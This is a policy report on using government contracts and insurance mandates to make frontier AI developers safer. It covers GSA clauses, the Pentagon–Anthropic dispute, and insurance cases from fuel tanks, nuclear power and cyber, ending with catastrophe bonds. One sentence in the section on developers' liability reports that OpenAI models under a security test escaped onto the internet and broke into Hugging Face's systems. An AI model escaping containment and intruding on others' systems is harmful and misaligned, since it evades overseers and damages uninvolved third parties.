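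GSA largely accepted Nvidia's view that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The flow-down term now applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. This is a sensible way to protect data, but it may leave out the company that matters most for safety, because the developer decides what a model has learned and which requests it refuses. If a contractor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer never handles the data and so takes on no duties. In Laufer and colleagues' model, duties that bind only the company adapting an AI model can give its developer a reason to invest less in safety.

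Some changes strengthened the clause. Allowing suspension at any time gives the government more power, and officials can enforce a narrower clause more easily. But companies with an interest in the outcome shaped the terms at each stage, and in the months between drafts some warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts.

### When the buyer wants fewer limits

The most contested terms of the March draft would have weakened safeguards. Under the draft, suppliers had to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Suppliers did not have to retrain a model to comply, but they did have to switch off some guardrails. The same draft asked them to warn GSA when they loosened their guardrails.

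The June draft limited the licence to the work described in the contract. Lawyers disagree about whether that draft kept the ban on refusals. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) wrote in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the ban was gone, whereas Letson and colleagues listed it among the terms that stayed largely the same. Will's account of the final version does not mention the ban, but the clause still overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it.

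Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the ban as a response to the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In later negotiations, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, but the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

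After the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label restricts the use of Claude by the military, and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the breakdown in late February.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designations in two courts because they relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued presence in its systems a national-security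 risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

In late October, while the legal fight was still going on, GSA agreed to a wider deal that gives federal agencies 40% off Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). One part of the government was treating Anthropic as a danger while another negotiated a discount with it, so the government does not act as a single buyer.

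The Pentagon's position has a serious case behind it. An elected government, rather than a supplier, should arguably decide which lawful weapons a military uses, and a commander has reason to distrust a tool whose maker may object to a mission. People who accept that argument would not count Anthropic's two limits as safety measures. But if they are safety measures, a careful company lost business because of them while a rival gained some. A common requirement is supposed to prevent this, but here the buyer's demand applied to all suppliers and pushed them towards fewer limits.

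### How much governments buy

A condition in a public contract can influence a developer only if losing the sales would matter to it. Based on public figures, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so the Pentagon's $200 million contract would have been roughly 0.3% of annual revenue even if the Pentagon had spent it all in one year. Civilian agencies added very little revenue for a while because Anthropic charged them $1 per user. Google was offering its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency.

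If governments spent ten times the value of the Pentagon contract on Claude every year, they would account for 3% of revenue. That total includes state, local and foreign governments and purchases through resellers. The true share is probably lower, although it may rise now that agencies pay for what they use. It is likely to be small for other frontier developers too, since they also sell mainly to consumers and businesses.

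The lower threshold in the worked example is 29% of sales, which for Anthropic would mean more than $19 billion of public purchases a year. Governments buy so much less than this that they would fall short even if the example's invented numbers were quite inaccurate.

Government buyers can use contracts to secure documentation, tests and notices, but contracts alone cannot make a frontier developer slow down. A developer with $2 billion of government sales would not give them up to avoid a $20 million testing programme, but it might well do so to avoid a long delay. Anthropic's revenue over six weeks is nearly $8 billion. If a six-week delay lost the company more than about a quarter of that, giving up $2 billion of government sales would cost it less.

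Direct sales understate a government's influence somewhat. The supply-chain designation affected what defence contractors could use in their Pentagon work, and a contractor may prefer to use one model throughout the company. A supplier may also value a government contract because being trusted by the government helps it win banks and hospitals as customers. These effects could raise the share of sales at stake, but they are very unlikely to raise it from 3% to 29%.

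### Do private buyers follow?

Public purchasing could matter more if private buyers copied it. The best evidence comes from buildings. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), by the economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel, matches Californian cities that required new public buildings to meet LEED, a rating system for environmentally friendly construction, with similar cities that had no such rule. The rules did not bind private developers, and the paper compares how often those developers registered projects for LEED in the two groups of cities.

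Private LEED registrations and the number of local building professionals with a LEED qualification both rose more in the cities with a rule. Public projects probably gave architects and engineers a reason to learn the standard, and private developers could then hire them. The main doubt is that green-minded cities may attract green-minded developers anyway. Simcoe and Toffel used matching to account for measurable differences between cities, and instrumental variables to look for changes unrelated to local tastes. Unmeasured local enthusiasm could still explain some of the increase.

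The General Services Administration (GSA) set a precedent in the mid-1980s, when it ordered about 5,000 Ford cars with driver's airbags. Carmakers sold very few such cars at the time. Airbags later became standard, but federal safety rules were also pushing carmakers toward them, so nobody can say how much the order contributed.

AI resembles these cases in some ways. Large public orders for model testing could support independent testers, whom private customers could also hire. If a developer sells everyone the same model, a safeguard trained into it for the government would reach private customers even faster than green building did. Unlike LEED, however, the GSA clause gives private buyers no recognised certificate to ask for, and the government has no duty to publish its test results.

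So far there is little sign that others are copying the clause, which is only a few weeks old. One software writer, Zava (2026), recommends in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that private buyers borrow the clause's combination of notice, access to the replacement model and tests by the buyer, but warns them not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power.

### Europe's model clauses and American states

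European public buyers can use stricter terms. In March 2025 a network of buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for AI purchases. The fuller version is for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in hiring and public benefits. This version requires the supplier to run a risk-management system, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The buyer can audit compliance. A lighter version covers other systems.

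Under such terms, a supplier with no safeguards is in breach from the first day, whereas the GSA notice would not affect it until something got worse. However, the European clauses are voluntary for buyers, and they leave matters such as price and liability to the main contract, so the penalty for a breach varies. They also suit a system built for a particular task better than a general chatbot, so they will often bind the company adapting a model and reach the model's developer only indirectly.

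American state contracts mostly lack such terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Some of these contracts last a decade or more.

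States can pool their demand through cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it without holding their own competition. A safety term, good or bad, would then reach many buyers with little extra negotiation. Pooling increases coverage among public buyers, but it cannot increase the public sector's share of the market.

### Refusing the contract, or splitting the product

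A developer that dislikes a condition can turn the contract down, as Anthropic was prepared to do. Competition strengthens the developer's position. The developer has plenty of private customers, while an agency that excludes the developer of the best model has to explain to its staff why they must use a worse one. Officials under that pressure may waive the condition or write it so loosely that every developer can meet it.

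A developer can instead make a separate version for the government. Anthropic already sells a product called Claude for Government. Filters, monitoring and limits on staff access can be confined to that version, so requiring them may not change what other customers get. Trained-in safeguards are harder to confine, because a second frontier model costs far more than a second set of filters. Security for the weights is also harder to confine if both versions run on the same model. A government that wanted its purchases to improve safety generally would therefore do best to ask for measures that are expensive to provide twice.

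Moving abroad gives a developer almost no protection from a contract condition, because a company in Singapore that wants an American contract has to meet the same conditions as any other. The Singaporean company might be worse off, since under the June draft contractors would have to favour models from companies incorporated in the United States. But a developer that already gets nearly all of its revenue from private customers doesn't need to move to avoid the condition.

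## Has insurance made other dangerous industries safer?

Nearly every company buys insurance, whoever its customers are, so insurers can reach companies that government buyers cannot. An insurer loses money when a client has an accident, which gives it a reason to demand precautions. In some industries these demands have probably prevented accidents. The best evidence comes from Michigan, where leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% relative to neighbouring states after owners had to buy private insurance. Nuclear insurers inspect plants closely, but others do too, so it is hard to isolate the insurers' effect. Cyber insurers seem to have done much less for security.

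### How insurance can weaken or strengthen care

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers act as private regulators and sometimes regulate better than governments do. According to *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, an insurer can charge careful clients less, inspect clients' premises, advise them, and refuse to pay a client that lied on its application. Insurers also fund research that no single client would pay for. Car insurers, for example, run an institute that crash-tests cars. They also lobbied for compulsory airbags.

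Sceptics, among them the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, reply that insurance first makes people less careful, because someone with cover has less reason to avoid a loss. This effect is known as moral hazard. On this view, insurers' inspections and discounts mostly restore care that insurance itself has reduced. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes from a wide review of the research that insurers can make an industry safer than it would be with no insurance, but only under certain conditions. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance services, and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

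A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be right. A safeguard costs a company $400,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 2% to 1%. This saves $1 million a year on average, so a company that pays for its own accidents will buy the safeguard. With full insurance at a flat premium, the insurer gets the whole saving and the company has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If the insurer can see the safeguard and cuts the premium by $1 million, the company will buy it, just as it would have without insurance.

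The result changes if the company owns just $30 million. It cannot lose more than that, so without insurance the safeguard saves it only $300,000 a year, and it does not buy the safeguard. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because it could not pay the damages a court might award. If the law requires this company to buy full cover and the insurer gives the same discount, the company takes more care than it would without insurance.

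Research on car insurance has found both good and bad effects on safety. Trout cites one study with strong evidence of moral hazard, meaning that drivers took less care because they were insured. In another, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. They were already safer than average when they signed up, so monitoring everyone might have a different effect.

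### Fuel tanks in Michigan

In the late 1980s, new federal rules required the owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to show that they could pay for a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund to pay for clean-ups. Fuel taxes provided most of the money, and owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

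Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Private premiums depended heavily on the equipment, as three insurers' yearly prices for a station with three tanks in 1997 show:

| Tanks and equipment | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, fibreglass, double-walled pipes | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
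| 1991, coated steel, corrosion protection | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 |
| 1985, bare steel, corrosion protection | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
| 1975, bare steel, no corrosion protection | Refused | $3,800 | $5,610 |

A state fund would have charged about $300 in every case, whereas private insurers' prices gave owners a reason to replace old tanks early and to choose better ones. At one large insurer's rates, a double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic tank but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value.

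The share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to the other two states. Yin and colleagues estimate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

Studies of insurance often go wrong because careful and careless companies choose different cover. This one avoids that problem because almost every owner used the state fund while it existed and Michigan's owners all lost it together. Yin and colleagues doubt that owners with private insurance hid leaks to keep their premiums down, because the fine for an unreported leak was $11,000 a day, officials tested the ground whenever an owner removed a tank, and anyone buying the site would test it too. However, they had no hard data on hidden leaks.

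The study compares risk-based premiums with a flat fee, not with no insurance, so its results could mean only that Michigan stopped a harm its own fund was causing. But uninsured stations would probably not have been careful either, since cleaning up a bad leak can cost more than a small station is worth. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?* that fines do not deter owners who can escape them through bankruptcy, and that owners ignore safety rules when regulators cannot afford to monitor every firm. Inspectors in the three states visited 10% to 40% of sites a year, while insurers asked about the tanks at every site they covered.

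### Nuclear power

American power companies were largely unwilling to build reactors in the 1950s without affordable insurance. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the companies' liability for an accident and required them to carry insurance. Insurers pooled their money in a joint underwriting association, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), to cover risks too large for any one of them.

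Reactor operators must buy as much private insurance as the market offers. When ANI raised its limit from $450 million to $500 million per site in January 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, raised the legal requirement to match, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023). If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, every reactor's owner contributes up to $24.7 million a year per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). That is about $2.3 billion a year across 95 reactors. The whole pool exceeds $16 billion, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

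The second layer gives each operator a stake in its competitors' safety, because every operator would have to help pay for a competitor's accident. The layer does less to encourage operators to run their own reactors safely, since the company that caused an accident would owe no more per reactor than the others.

Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspect nuclear plants and use what they find to set an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to the premium. According to Trout, these ratings match the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and a mostly private industry safety index fairly well. In *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, Gudgel (2023) also found a relationship between premiums and measures of nuclear safety.

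This is good evidence that the insurers can tell safer plants from riskier ones, but weaker evidence that they made any plant safer. Serious incidents have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But the NRC and an industry body inspect the same plants, and American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes the insurers' inspections as a supplement to those other inspections. There are also no uninsured American plants to compare with.

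The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they were allowing for about one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government-commissioned estimate was one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. They may have been partly lucky, since insurers usually add a margin for risks they don't understand, which would make their estimate look accurate if the risk turned out to be high.

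Even in nuclear power, insurers bear only a small part of the financial risk. After inflation, the maximum cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is not much higher than it was in 1957, and the worst accidents would cost far more than that.

### Pollution and cyberattacks

According to Trout, a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues found that pollution liability insurance made Chinese firms less careful, while a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues found a weak benefit at best. Trout thinks insurance does more to prevent rare, expensive accidents such as oil spills than to prevent routine pollution, partly because insurers can't justify much inspection for a small policy.

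Cyber insurance is the most discouraging case. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, hoping that insurers would spread good security as fire insurers had spread sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that cyber insurance helped companies cover their losses from attacks and avoid liability for them, but did little to prevent them.

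Cyber insurers had poor data because companies did not have to report most attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. Insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

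Insurers also struggled to see how secure a client was. Most relied on long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if some old accounts lacked it. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a client that improved its security paid the same as before. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also says that cyber insurers never built a way to verify clients' security, although the market had about 20 years to mature.

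Some insurers may have made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. After a breach, the lawyers they supply sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use the record in court. This lowers the client's liability but doesn't make another breach less likely.

Trout (2026) gives the best reply in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Cyber insurers have recently begun to scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form, and they have largely agreed to require certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also gives insurers some credit for making multi-factor authentication standard. A company that can't get cover without a protection has a reason to install it even if doing so doesn't lower its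 premium.

Trout adds that crude premiums still do some good, because they rise with a company's size and so discourage it from expanding too fast. This is true, but the benefit is limited because no premium based on sales alone could make care the better choice. In the two-firm example earlier in this report, skipping care earns a firm 20 more than taking care. A premium of 10% of sales would reduce that gain only to 18, since the careless firm sells more and so pays more.

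Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017 claims came to only 32.4% of premiums, although the NotPetya attack that year caused about $3 billion in insured losses. But an insurer can make money from badly protected clients if it charges them enough and excludes the worst attacks. Both sides of this debate argue mainly from how insurers behave. A comparison of breaches, like Yin and colleagues' comparison of leaks, would be more convincing.

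### What the more successful insurers had in common

Insurers that specialise in one industry tend to be better at preventing losses, and Trout notes that even the sceptics accept this. ANI has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff, whereas a general insurer may have nobody who can assess a reactor.

Many of the best-known successes are mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders. Members pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to press careless members to improve, and they know the business well enough to notice carelessness. An investor-owned insurer has to learn the business from outside. American nuclear operators own a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. According to the rating agency AM Best, it can demand an extra payment of ten times a member's annual premium, though it has never done so. A member that pays $2 million a year could owe another $20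 million after a disaster at someone else's plant.

However, this mutual insures its members' own property, which they want to protect anyway. ANI, which is investor-owned, covers harm to the public. The nuclear industry therefore provides little evidence that mutuals protect the public better than investor-owned insurers do, and specialisation may matter as much as ownership.

The size of the possible loss matters too. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more of an insurer's attention than smaller ones. But insurers avoid covering losses that are too large or too unfamiliar, and once an insurer excludes a risk, it has no financial reason to help reduce it. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they then excluded terrorism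 or raised its price steeply.

Clear liability also helps, because without it an insurer may find it cheaper to fight claims in court than to prevent accidents. In the 1910s American states began to make employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and employers' insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though some of that decline came from better machinery. The Cato Institute article reports some direct evidence that tying premiums to a firm's injury record improved safety, especially at larger firms.

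Finally, the law required insurance for the fuel tanks, the reactors and the workers, while cyber insurance has generally been optional. A mandate reaches overconfident companies, which are the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily. It also protects the insurer's investment in prevention, because a client that has become safer cannot then drop its insurance, though it can still switch to another insurer.

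### Price wars among insurers

Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition between insurers to improve safety. An insurer that knows about the $400,000 safeguard can require it and offer clients a better deal than its rivals by passing on most of the $1 million saving.

Insurance does less to make an industry safer when the insurer has to spend money to discover a safeguard. Suppose an insurer spends $200,000 studying a client's operations. Once the client has installed the safeguard, a rival that spent nothing on research can offer the same cover for up to $200,000 less. Each insurer would rather let another pay for the research, just as AI developers would rather let a competitor pay for safety research that everyone can use.

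Insurers also compete by scrutinizing clients less. Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and clients press cyber insurers to keep their assessments light, and many insurers still use questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients. This pressure grows in a soft market, when insurers cut prices to win business. In a new line of insurance, some insurers deliberately charge too little to gain market share and claims data. If the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, the people who set the price may have left before the claims arrive.

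Tank insurance still gave owners a good reason to replace old tanks when insurers competed for their business. Insurer A refused to cover the 1975 tanks in the table, and their owner could go to B or C instead, but B charged more than four times as much for them as for new tanks. Any insurer could easily check a tank's age and material, and none could profit for long by ignoring them. A company's cybersecurity is much harder to check, which makes it easier for a lax insurer to undercut a strict one.

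One remedy is to have fewer insurers. ANI has a monopoly on some of the cover that nuclear operators must buy, so they cannot avoid its inspections by switching insurers. Trout cites research, including work on Swiss housing insurance, in which monopoly insurers spent more on prevention. But a monopoly insurer may prefer not to raise the industry's standards where companies are liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, because courts often judge what is reasonable by what the industry normally does.

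A regulator can instead keep several insurers and set minimum terms for all of them. Trout recommends accepting only insurers with high financial-strength ratings, so that a weak insurer cannot win business by charging too little to cover future claims. This keeps premiums from falling too low, but it does not protect the quality of inspections. If the law requires every company to buy insurance but lets competing insurers set the safety conditions, careless companies can look for the insurer with the weakest conditions.

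## Could insurance terms discipline the developers of advanced AI?

Insurers have little influence over frontier developers today because they sell them hardly any cover against a catastrophe. A law could require developers to buy such cover, but the price alone would probably not make them more careful, since even an expensive policy would cost Anthropic only about a day's revenue each year. An insurer's right to refuse cover could do much more to make developers careful, provided that uninsured developers are barred from selling their models and cannot insure themselves instead.

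### What insurers sell today

Insurers wrote most business policies without AI in mind. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most policies still neither included nor excluded it in September. Courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour, so the omission could cost insurers a great deal, and many now want to exclude AI.

The Insurance Services Office, which publishes standard wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to exclude AI, according to CSIS, and by April state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI. Some insurers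 may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to.

A few insurers cover AI, on conditions. Munich Re assesses a model before insuring it, and pays out if the model performs worse than an agreed level. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover against errors and poor performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells up to $50 million, but only to companies whose AI agents meet a standard called AIUC-1. Outside testers check every quarter whether the agents meet it.

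These policies mostly cover companies that use AI or sell products built on it, so their conditions bind the company adapting an AI model, not the developer that trained it. In Laufer and colleagues' theoretical model, this arrangement can backfire.

### What developers carry

Frontier developers have some insurance, but apparently none that would cover a disaster costing billions. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in late 2025. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic also warned in its IPO filing that its policies might not provide "sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could do, as reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig,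 2026).

Existing policies also contain older exclusions. Trout considers it almost certain that they exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a model helped someone black out a power grid, its developer would probably have to pay any damages itself.

Developers limit some of their exposure by contract. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual-property claims. But a contract cannot limit what a developer owes to people and companies that haven't signed it. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI.

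Trout thinks insurance could help most with large accidents that harm people other than the developer's customers. Customers have less reason to stop buying a product when it harms someone else than when it fails them.

### The $20 billion test

Trout tested which developers are judgment-proof by asking which of them could survive a sudden $20 billion bill. He chose this sum because no company seems to have assembled more commercial insurance than that, so it is the most that insurers could cover.

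In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt, as would Anthropic unless its investors rescued it. OpenAI was hard to judge because it had lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, but investors valued it at $300 billion and might have put in more money.

Anthropic could probably now borrow or raise the money to pay the bill. Trout put its revenue at about $2 billion a year, so the bill would have equalled ten years of sales. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, it would equal less than four months of sales. Not all of that revenue would be available to pay the bill, and a disaster would drive some customers away. But PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, whose contracts would slow their departure.

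*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) notes that Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic would need almost two years of revenue to pay for damage on Katrina's scale, and no company could pay for a pandemic. Losses too large for the leading developers are mostly too large for insurers as well, so insurance would mostly cover losses that these developers could afford themselves.

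Trout concludes that the race for market share matters more than inability to pay. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and doubts that their chief executives would behave much differently. This is only an intuition, but it is consistent with Anthropic's filing, in which the company told investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

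Trout gives two reasons why developers take too little care, besides the temptation to let a rival pay for safety research. A disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, yet each would rather leave prevention to the others. The company most willing to race ahead is also probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

### Why refusal matters more than price

The same thought experiment is a reason not to rely on premiums. If $20 billion in cash would not change a chief executive's decisions, a much smaller yearly premium is unlikely to change them.

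Suppose Anthropic had to buy $2 billion of catastrophe cover at an annual premium of 10%, a price Trout considers exorbitant. It would pay $200 million a year, slightly more than one day's revenue. If the insurer halved the premium in return for a six-week delay to a new model, Anthropic would save $100 million. Its revenue over six weeks is nearly $8 billion, so the discount would pay for the delay only if the delay cost less than about 1.3% of that revenue. Discounts could therefore pay for extra testing or better security, but not for a long delay.

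An insurer's refusal to cover a developer has more effect if the law bars uninsured developers from the market, because the developer then loses all its sales there. The insurer's conditions would in effect become conditions for selling a model. In the two-firm example, a firm takes care whatever its rival does if it would otherwise lose more than 40% of its sales. Exclusion from a large market such as the United States could probably cause a loss of that size, but the loss of government contracts could not.

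### Two ways to write a mandate

Trout outlines a weak and a strong version of an insurance mandate. They differ partly in how they treat captive insurers, insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. A "pure" captive insures only its parent.

| Feature | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and companies that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
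| Harms | A wide range, many of them small and frequent | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for harms such as infrastructure failure or biological weapons |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including a pure captive | Insurers with a high financial rating; no pure captives |

Trout expects the broad version of the mandate to achieve almost nothing. Several insurers would probably compete to sell the coverage. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them, underprice policies to win customers, and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own.

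The narrow version has the opposite problem, because hardly any insurers would sell the cover. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, with annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. If a government simply imposed the mandate, frontier development would then stop because developers couldn't buy the required insurance, and Trout does not want that.

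He proposes two solutions, both of which the nuclear industry has used. Developers could form their own mutual insurer or, if they did not, the government could make existing insurers cover them jointly at higher premiums. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, favour a mutual that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research.

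A mutual might also ease the antitrust problem that stops rivals from agreeing on safety directly. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal statute, exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, but not from claims that they organised a boycott. The mutual therefore could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. The exemption is much less certain to cover a condition that delays every member's next model.

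AIUC is the insurance company that employs Trout, though he completed the research before he joined and AIUC did not fund it.

The narrow design is clearly the better of the two, but a mutual of frontier developers would be unusual. It might have only five members. If each paid $200 million a year, the mutual would need two years of premiums to cover a single $2 billion claim, so it would also need starting capital or the right to demand extra payments after a disaster. Its members would also vote on one another's safety conditions while competing for the same customers, so they might agree on cheap safeguards and avoid any that would slow them down. The threat of having to buy cover from outside insurers would counteract this only if developers believed it.

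### Pricing a risk with no history

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are few for AI. AI-related losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and no insurer has yet had to cover a catastrophe. The models also change every few months, so last year's claims may be of little use for predicting next year's.

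Trout replies that every new risk lacks a history at first, and that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was. An insurer can attack a working model to look for weaknesses, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a reactor. It can also require specific protections without knowing exactly how much each reduces the risk.

In Trout's survey of past disasters, insurers priced dangers fairly well once they had noticed them, even with little data, but failed badly with dangers they had not thought of, such as the attacks of September 2001 and the long business closures of the pandemic. Trout therefore wants insurers to work through imagined AI disasters regularly, as the American terrorism insurance programme requires for terrorism.

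Insurers' limited access to advanced models is a more practical obstacle. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a proposal for a new insurance company, rejected frontier developers as customers because they are large enough to do without outside insurance and know far more about their models than an insurer could. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly assess the most advanced models, partly because developers released some of them only to selected users. Mandatory insurance would help, because developers would need cover and insurers could refuse it for models they had not examined. Insurers would still need staff who could understand the models, and most people with that expertise work for the developers.

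### Losses beyond any insurer's capital

American property and casualty insurers hold about $1.1 trillion in spare capital to cover all the risks they insure, from hurricanes to car crashes. They can promise to pay out more than they hold because their customers rarely all make claims at once. But a flaw in a widely used AI model could lead thousands of companies to make claims for the same mistake on the same day.

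Some proposals would pay for AI losses from several layers of funding. A July 2026 report by AIUC staff, insurers and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere suggested about $500 million of private insurance, with an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars above it. CSIS would add the federal government as the top layer, as in nuclear power. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes a similar structure with compulsory private insurance at the bottom.

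A free government guarantee would let developers keep the profits from risky work while taxpayers bore the losses. Trout (2024) instead proposes requiring developers of the largest models to pay the government a premium that reflects their risk. The premium would work like a tax on risk, and the government could spend the money on safety. However, officials would have to judge how dangerous each developer was, which is as hard for them as for insurers.

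Each insurer cares only about losses in its own layer, however many layers there are. If its liability stops at $2 billion, a $2 billion disaster and a $200 billion disaster cost it the same. Trout replies that measures against the smaller disaster also tend to prevent the larger one. This seems right for security, because a thief who stole a model's weights could cause either. It is less convincing for dangers that might appear only in much more capable models.

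### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply money that insurers lack. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes on to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly return. If a defined disaster happened, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it.

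The return on the bonds has to exceed the expected loss by a wide margin, because investors dislike risks they can't measure. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the fund each year and add four to six times that amount, for a total yearly cost of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, and that regulators could make the bonds compulsory.

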